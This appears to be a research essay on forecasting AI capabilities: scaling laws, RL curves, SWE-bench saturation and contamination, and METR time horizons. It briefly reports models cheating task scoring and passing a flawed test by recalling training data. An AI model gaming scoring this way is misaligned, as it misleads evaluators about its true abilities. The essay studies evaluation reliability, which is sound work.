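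Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict abilities that the smaller models didn't yet have. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model some further training on examples of one task. They found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that more examples move the threshold further. They described the shift with an "emergence law":

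E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants to estimate. (C does not stand for computing power here.) The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, noted the loss at which the ability appeared each time, and extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. They used this to predict when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

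The researchers fitted the law using only models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. Its predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks, but only over a limited range. They could still predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than it required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on a test of common sense. If a lab quadrupled its training computation every year, this would mean about a year's notice at best and less than six months at worst.

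Snell and colleagues also forecast performance on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent of the problems. They estimated that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, plausibly between 250 and 500 billion, if Meta trained larger versions of the model on the same data. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they could not check this. They wrote that their method fell "far short" of the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's forecast. They also doubted that fine-tuning would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

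### How often task trends hold

These successes came from tasks that researchers had chosen, and performance was less predictable across a broader sample. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39 percent) showed a smooth, predictable trend in performance as loss fell. On the others, performance fluctuated, worsened, rose and then fell, showed no trend or suddenly improved.

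Seemingly minor choices also changed the trend. As models improved, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one set of experiments but rose smoothly in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Scores on a reading test called BoolQ seemed to follow no trend until the researchers included a wider range of models. Part of the irregularity therefore comes from how the experiments were done, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome it.

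Two papers from 2026 give some support to the hope that task performance can be predicted. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, under controlled conditions, task accuracy often follows a simple power law in computing power, although task trends are generally considerably noisier than trends in loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts task performance with a neural network instead of one formula for every task. The network learns from how well a model predicts individual tokens, and its forecasts beat a standard S-shaped curve by an average of 44 percent across 66 tasks.

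Careless training of the small models is another source of error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters while varying their hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning speed, that developers choose before training. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings at each size, and still couldn't estimate one with 16. They could estimate a rough law with 64 combinations, but needed 256 for an accurate one. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. Many researchers may therefore have tuned their small models badly and wrongly concluded that small models are uninformative.

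But this law predicts loss, and predicting ability from loss requires another assumption. The paper relies on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. This helps a lab compare two designs cheaply, but it is less useful for forecasting the next generation of models if the lab changes the data too. Nor can a lab use it to tell which abilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

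### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these experiments concern pretraining. That was a reasonable focus in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, with little effect from later training on human feedback. Today's coding agents get much more of their ability from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. A forecast based on pretraining alone could miss most of what such an agent learns afterwards.

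Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for RL and found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount C of RL computation, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) and correctly predicted performance at 100,000.

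The model was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested on problems from the same collection. The formula also assumes a fixed model, fixed data and a stable training method. Just increasing the numerical precision of the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. Labs keep improving their methods, which changes the curve they are trying to extend.

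Prediction across model sizes has worked in mathematics too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the prediction was close.

Coding ability seems harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Their predictions held up for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning. Over the first 200 steps, a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising fitted the results almost equally well. The curves diverged only later, and which one fitted better depended on the training data. The run trained only on mathematics problems stayed closer to the rising curve, while a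 run that also included coding problems levelled off. A lab partway through such a run may therefore be unable to tell from its results whether the gains are about to end.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a reason to think that repeated sampling could give some warning. In their account, RL mostly makes a model favour strategies it already used occasionally. On a task called BoxNet, for example, RL raised the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, but even before RL the model could solve 34 percent when it had 1,024 attempts. Testers who had sampled the original model that many times would have found much of this ability, but not all of it, because after RL the model solved 51 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

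None of these experiments involves anything close to an agent that spends days on a software project. RL research on long sequences of actions mostly uses games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow regular laws for an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, and noted that few such studies exist. Games are easier to study because they can run millions of times at little cost and give an exact score, whereas a large software project is slow and its results are often hard to judge.

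Instead of running small-scale training experiments, forecasters can extrapolate from the results of models that labs have already released. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted models' general ability from their release dates, and agents' scores from that general ability. It forecast that by early 2026 agents would score 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, with simple elicitation and 85 percent with strong elicitation.

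Forecasts by date also assume that the way labs make progress stays much the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with labs turning to reinforcement learning and "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier pace would have predicted just over half of the progress made in the following two years.

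## Coding benchmark scores and their limits

A forecast based on released models can be no more reliable than the benchmark scores it uses. SWE-bench was the best-known programming benchmark from 2023 to early 2026. Its scores gave the public adequate warning that AI systems were learning to repair software, but the scores stopped being informative while the systems were still improving.

### How SWE-bench works

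SWE-bench uses faults that people reported and programmers repaired in 12 open-source projects written in Python. For each fault, a model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and must produce a patch, meaning a set of changes to that code. In one example, someone reported that a check on usernames accepted names ending in a line break, and the repair tightened the pattern that a username must match.

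The model then earns credit only if its patch passes every test in two hidden sets. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set checks that whatever worked before still works.

Some of the original problems were unfair because their reports were vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to fix this in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

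SWE-bench tasks are small. In the sample used in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the human-written fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse.) SWE-bench therefore tests whether an agent can finish a specified task, and even a perfect score would not show that the agent can plan a long project.

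### From 2 percent to saturation

In 2023 the best model the benchmark's creators tested, Claude 2, solved about 2 percent of the original problems. By early 2025, according to METR, the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of the somewhat fairer Verified problems. In the six months before February 2026, the record rose slowly from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. A table compiled in June by R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6 percent, Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5.

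The benchmark scores gave good warning of agents that could repair specified faults. They were public and measured a specific ability, and anyone following them had more than a year between the first weak results and agents that solved half the problems.

Scores rose faster on the next benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its public part went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Partway through that period, in December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reported a record of 56.4 percent.

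Developers have kept replacing tests since then. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to carry out through a computer's command line, had reached version 4.0 by September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent on version 2.1 and 42.0 percent on version 4.0. Vellum, a company that makes tools for building AI products, took the second figure from OpenAI's results. The score fell because the test had changed, but a reader who saw only the newest scores could easily think that agents were still poor at this kind of work.

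FrontierCode is designed to measure whether a software project would accept the code an AI system writes. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such agents score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist covering correctness, side effects, style and the project's conventions. The scores below, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are for FrontierCode's second version and for another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE.

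| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, but less than four points higher than Opus 5.5. The comparison between models isn't quite even, because Gemini ran at medium effort on FrontierCode and might have scored higher with more computing time. The table also omits OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

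A score near 50 percent is also weak evidence of the largest job a model can help with. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI suspected that flaws in SWE-bench Verified, rather than a levelling off in coding agents, might explain the slow progress on the benchmark before February 2026. It examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found that 59.4 percent of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

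Most of the flawed problems had tests that required something the report didn't mention. In one case the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the report described only one fault, but the tests checked for three because the original programmer had fixed them all at once.

OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4 percent error rate applies only to those problems. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI puts the share of flawed problems lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

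The other issue was contamination, which means a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, and labs train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem description for some problems. Given part of one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including the names in the code.

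Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test. The test for one problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name around the relevant version, and included one in its solution.

If OpenAI's audit is right, a model with no inside knowledge should score no higher than about 84 percent. Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent, so it must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed problems. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, or the model may have remembered or guessed what the tests required. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the rise since February as new ability.

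OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, which raises scores by letting incomplete repairs pass, while overly strict tests lower scores. Nobody can correct a published score for these faults without knowing which tasks the model passed.

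### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would refuse

Even a fair test checks only what the code does. People who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone.

To measure the difference, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects and had them review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. Five models had written the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their reasons.

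Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 repairs written by humans that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR treated that rate as a score of 100. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34 percent would therefore score 50.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Many had poor style or did not follow the project's standards, but some broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault.

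The reasons patches were rejected changed from model to model. Claude 4 Opus did barely better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acceptance, but fewer of its rejected patches failed the tests, and more had code quality as their only serious problem. A lab that counted only accepted patches would have seen almost no progress between the two models, although the newer one's work was closer to acceptable.

The acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks and can't be distinguished from chance when only the record-setting models are counted. METR also does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human programmers usually can, and better prompting might have removed many of the complaints. All five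 models are also well behind those of late 2026.

A warning that overstates what AI can do is usually safer than one that understates it, because it makes people prepare early. But it can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. A manager who read in early 2025 that AI could resolve half of all software bugs, and then watched programmers struggle with its output, had some reason to doubt the next announcement.

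Models can rank in a different order when the quality of their code is scored. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two scores for each model, a basic one and a stricter one that also covers design and taste. GPT-5.5 led on the basic score with 56.8 percent, against 46.5 for Fable 5. On the stricter score, Fable 5 had 29.1 percent and GPT-5.5 had 15.9, which also put it behind Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The stricter score would probably be more useful to a safety team that wants to know which model is closest to working without correction.

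### Saturation and the price of harder tests

Labs have often cited a model's failures on hard tests as evidence that it is not yet dangerous. They lose this evidence once a model passes nearly all of those tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU became saturated. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. Scores may also be saturating on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Vellum notes that models from several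 companies scored around 74 percent in September, with overlapping margins of error.

Each generation of harder tests costs more than the last. METR, which measures the length of task that models can finish, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do the same tasks for comparison. Lee calculates that one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000 in wages, not including the cost of designing and checking the tasks.

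A leading lab can easily afford this, though it is a large sum for a nonprofit. Time and people are probably the tighter limits. A 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do one, since some would have to leave their jobs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, even the enlarged set of tasks METR introduced that winter was already nearly saturated. A test that takes a year to build could be out of date by the time it is finished if scores rise as fast as they did on SWE-bench Pro.

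Longer tasks are also harder to score. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, that its goals shift, and that colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. Designers can remove these complications to make a month-long project easy to grade, but then the project no longer resembles the work the test is supposed to represent.

AI can reduce some of the work that goes into coding benchmarks. OpenAI's agents found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro by running tests and reading the surrounding code. So far AI helps mainly with checking tests that people have written, since models are still poor at designing new ones.

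### Whether progress has sped up

Old tests saturate and new ones replace them, so researchers need a way to join the results into a longer record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four such records: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

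The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a specific date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. A curve that fits past data only because it is flexible does badly on this test.

Three of the four records showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fit the data well, so Epoch AI could not tell which kind of growth this was. If progress changed speed once, forecasters can extend the new line, but if it is still accelerating, each further step will give less lead time than the one before.

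Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Labs have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, which may explain the result. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

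Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating records consist largely of programming and mathematics. Labs have worked especially hard on both, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning and easy to turn into benchmarks. The skills that improve fastest are therefore likely to be the ones that researchers measure best. Progress could be slower at deciding what to build, or at noticing weeks into a project that the plan was wrong, and these records would not show it.

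### Rank without distance

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that such records can show acceleration at all. Lewis distinguishes ranking things from measuring the distance between them. A thermometer does both, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. A pupil who gets six answers right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that doesn't show the pupil is 50 percent better. Benchmark scores are like the pupils' marks. A rise from 20 to 30 percent may take a small improvement in ability and a rise from 80 to 90 a huge one, or the reverse.

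The Epoch Capabilities Index is supposed to solve this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes the following relationship:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With α set to 1, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. These distances depend on the shape of the curve, which the researchers chose and assumed to be basically the same for every benchmark. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but give different distances.

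Lewis offers another explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. The index may therefore have come to favour them. METR's tasks could have a similar fault, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If so, steady improvement would look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark that does not combine task sets in this way, showed no acceleration.

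Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. Epoch AI can explain the WeirdML results equally well by that benchmark's ban on tools. Running a single unchanged set of tasks, with tools allowed, on models from before and after 2024 could separate the two explanations. If progress sped up on those tasks too, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not be the cause. Lewis's objection also leaves open the opposite error, since a poor scale could hide a real acceleration as easily as create a false one.

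The objection is a more serious problem for calling progress "gradual". Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that capabilities will make no large jumps while inputs grow gradually, but the size of a jump depends on the measure used. An agent's success rate on single steps of a 50-step task can rise gradually while its success rate on the whole task rises suddenly, and on Lewis's view neither rate is the true measure of its ability.

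Measuring progress in months avoids this problem, because a month is always about the same length. A lab can pick a kind of work it cares about and record when a model first completes a tenth of it without correction, and when one first completes nine tenths. The time between those dates is the lead time, whatever the shape of the curve. On SWE-bench Pro, models went from solving under a quarter of the tasks to solving four fifths in eight months, although the broken tasks make both figures less reliable. That is enough time for a lab to respond, but probably not for a legislature.

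## Trends in the length of task AI can finish

METR measures an AI model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's chart of time horizons may be the best-known warning sign in AI. Even *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal."

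### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The timings came from more than 800 attempts, which took people 2,529 hours in total.

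According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project. When several of them finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. If nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.

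METR then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it several times on each task. Software scores the attempts, and staff check for cases where the model cheated the scoring. Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of finishing a 15-minute task, 50 percent for a one-hour task and 20 percent for a four-hour task. METR estimates h for each model and plots the horizons against release dates. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

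A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore not have fixed many of its failures.

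### The record since March 2025

In March 2025 the best model Kwa and colleagues had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although the pace might have picked up in 2024. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the length of task AI can finish now depended heavily on the starting year. It was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Some of the apparent speed came from the change of tasks, because the old set gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

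Models soon became too capable for these tasks to measure, as had happened with the coding benchmarks. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, its chart had no firm figure for the strongest models. At the pace METR later reported, the horizon could have doubled nearly twice in that time.

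METR resumed testing with new, harder tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Task length rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in about 20 months, doubling five times, or once every four months. Comparisons over shorter periods can mislead. The figures of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November come from different sets of tasks, so the doubling time of nearly eight months they imply may be unreliable.

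### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that a computer can't score reliably. Models had to design new tests of AI ability and grade philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research, where somebody has to decide what is worth measuring and recognise a weak argument before spending money on an experiment.

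METR's staff may have judged the designs strictly. In METR's study of SWE-bench repairs, maintainers rejected about a third of the repairs written by people, so it would help to know how many human designs the staff would call useful. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on these hard-to-score tasks. Still, it is striking that models that can finish a 27-hour programming task half the time did not produce a single useful design.

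Models fell short on the more creative tests, probably because reinforcement learning works best on answers a computer can check, and researchers may need months to find out whether a new line of research was a good choice. If skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to such choices, an agent could complete month-long projects from a specification and still be unable to develop software unaided. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often questions claims about AI progress, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results.

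### Lead time from 27 hours

A person's working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. To find the number of doublings needed to reach a target, divide the target by 27 hours and take the base-2 logarithm of the result. A working month is 2.6 doublings away and a working year is 6.2. The table converts these doublings into months from November 2026.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling | Months if the first doubling takes 3.6 and each later one takes 10% less |
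|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18 | 8.7 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 17 |

At the recent pace, models would reach a month-long horizon around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original projection. That is enough time for a lab to prepare but not for most legislatures. Legislatures would have about twice as long at the older pace, when the horizon doubled every seven months.

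The right-hand column shows the effect of a mild acceleration. The second doubling would take 3.2 months, the third 2.9, and so on, so AI would reach the year-long horizon in about 17 months instead of 22. The formula eventually gives absurd results, because even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 36 months in total. But it is plausible for the first few doublings, and if the pace did accelerate this way, a planner who had assumed a constant pace would have about five months less lead time than expected.

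These dates are for a 50 percent success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, today's 27-hour horizon would be about five and a half hours at 80 percent success, and models would take 18 months to reach a month-long horizon at that rate, compared with nine and a half months at 50 percent.

Unaided development probably requires a much higher success rate. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or higher. To measure a horizon at 99 percent, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its whole January set contains.

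The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. Most work that lasts for months involves other people, but METR notes that none of the tasks required back-and-forth with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project without regular feedback from a manager.

Finally, the calculation extends the trend far beyond any tasks that have been timed. No task in the January set took longer than 30 hours. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take a year. The horizon would double three more times during that year at the current pace.

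A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. An agent that needs half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to correct. METR had to examine Anthropic's internal data to estimate the effect on research there.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The Transformer article argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real programming to support large conclusions. Kwa and colleagues had checked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its environment changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays an ability without slowing its growth. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the finding may not extend to work that depends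 on judgment.

METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons varied widely. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In a reply on Transformer, the same critic argued that this was not independent support, because many of the human times were guesses, the tasks were similarly unrealistic, and labs train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. METR's author partly agrees, saying that labs can train on any task a computer can score, so it is hard to write such a task without overstating how well models do at real work.

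Time horizons appear much shorter in records of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR horizons, then compared these estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

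Part of this gap may come from differences in how well the people used for comparison know the code. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's figures assume researchers who already know the project, a ten-hour task by METR's measure might be a one- or two-hour task by OpenAI's. Adjusting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold.

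A constant gap would only postpone the dates in the table. Even the full 33-fold gap would delay them by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the 3.6-month doubling time wouldn't apply to this work. Four months is a short record, though, and Naam acknowledges the objections that the index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

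Epoch AI had six models attempt tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee. An official who read only the METR chart would probably overestimate how much ordinary work AI can now do alone.

### Uncertain horizons and a steadier doubling time

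METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The critique *How to game the METR plot* concluded that there was too little data to say anything reliable. With the January tasks, the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and just over 12 hours. It is still wide, mainly because there are too few long tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

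The choice of tasks can change a result substantially. In March, METR (2026) checked its 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 and found that it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR's public tasks were excluded. The difference came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

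The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell to nine hours when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the success rate predicted for long ones. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter, even though a model without them would be better than the real one.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Because noise tends to exaggerate extreme values, the tasks that appear longest are probably somewhat shorter than they seem, which inflates the highest horizon estimates.

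The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, so getting a horizon wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the slope of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November by redoing the analysis without treating human times as exact. The new analysis accounted for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

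If the same factor of 2.3 applies to the latest figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, that factor is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, so a month-long horizon would arrive in 5 to 14 months instead of nine and a half. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would move that date by less than a month. People planning safeguards should therefore worry less about the exact horizon than about whether the pace will change.

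An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham of METR was similarly concerned that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

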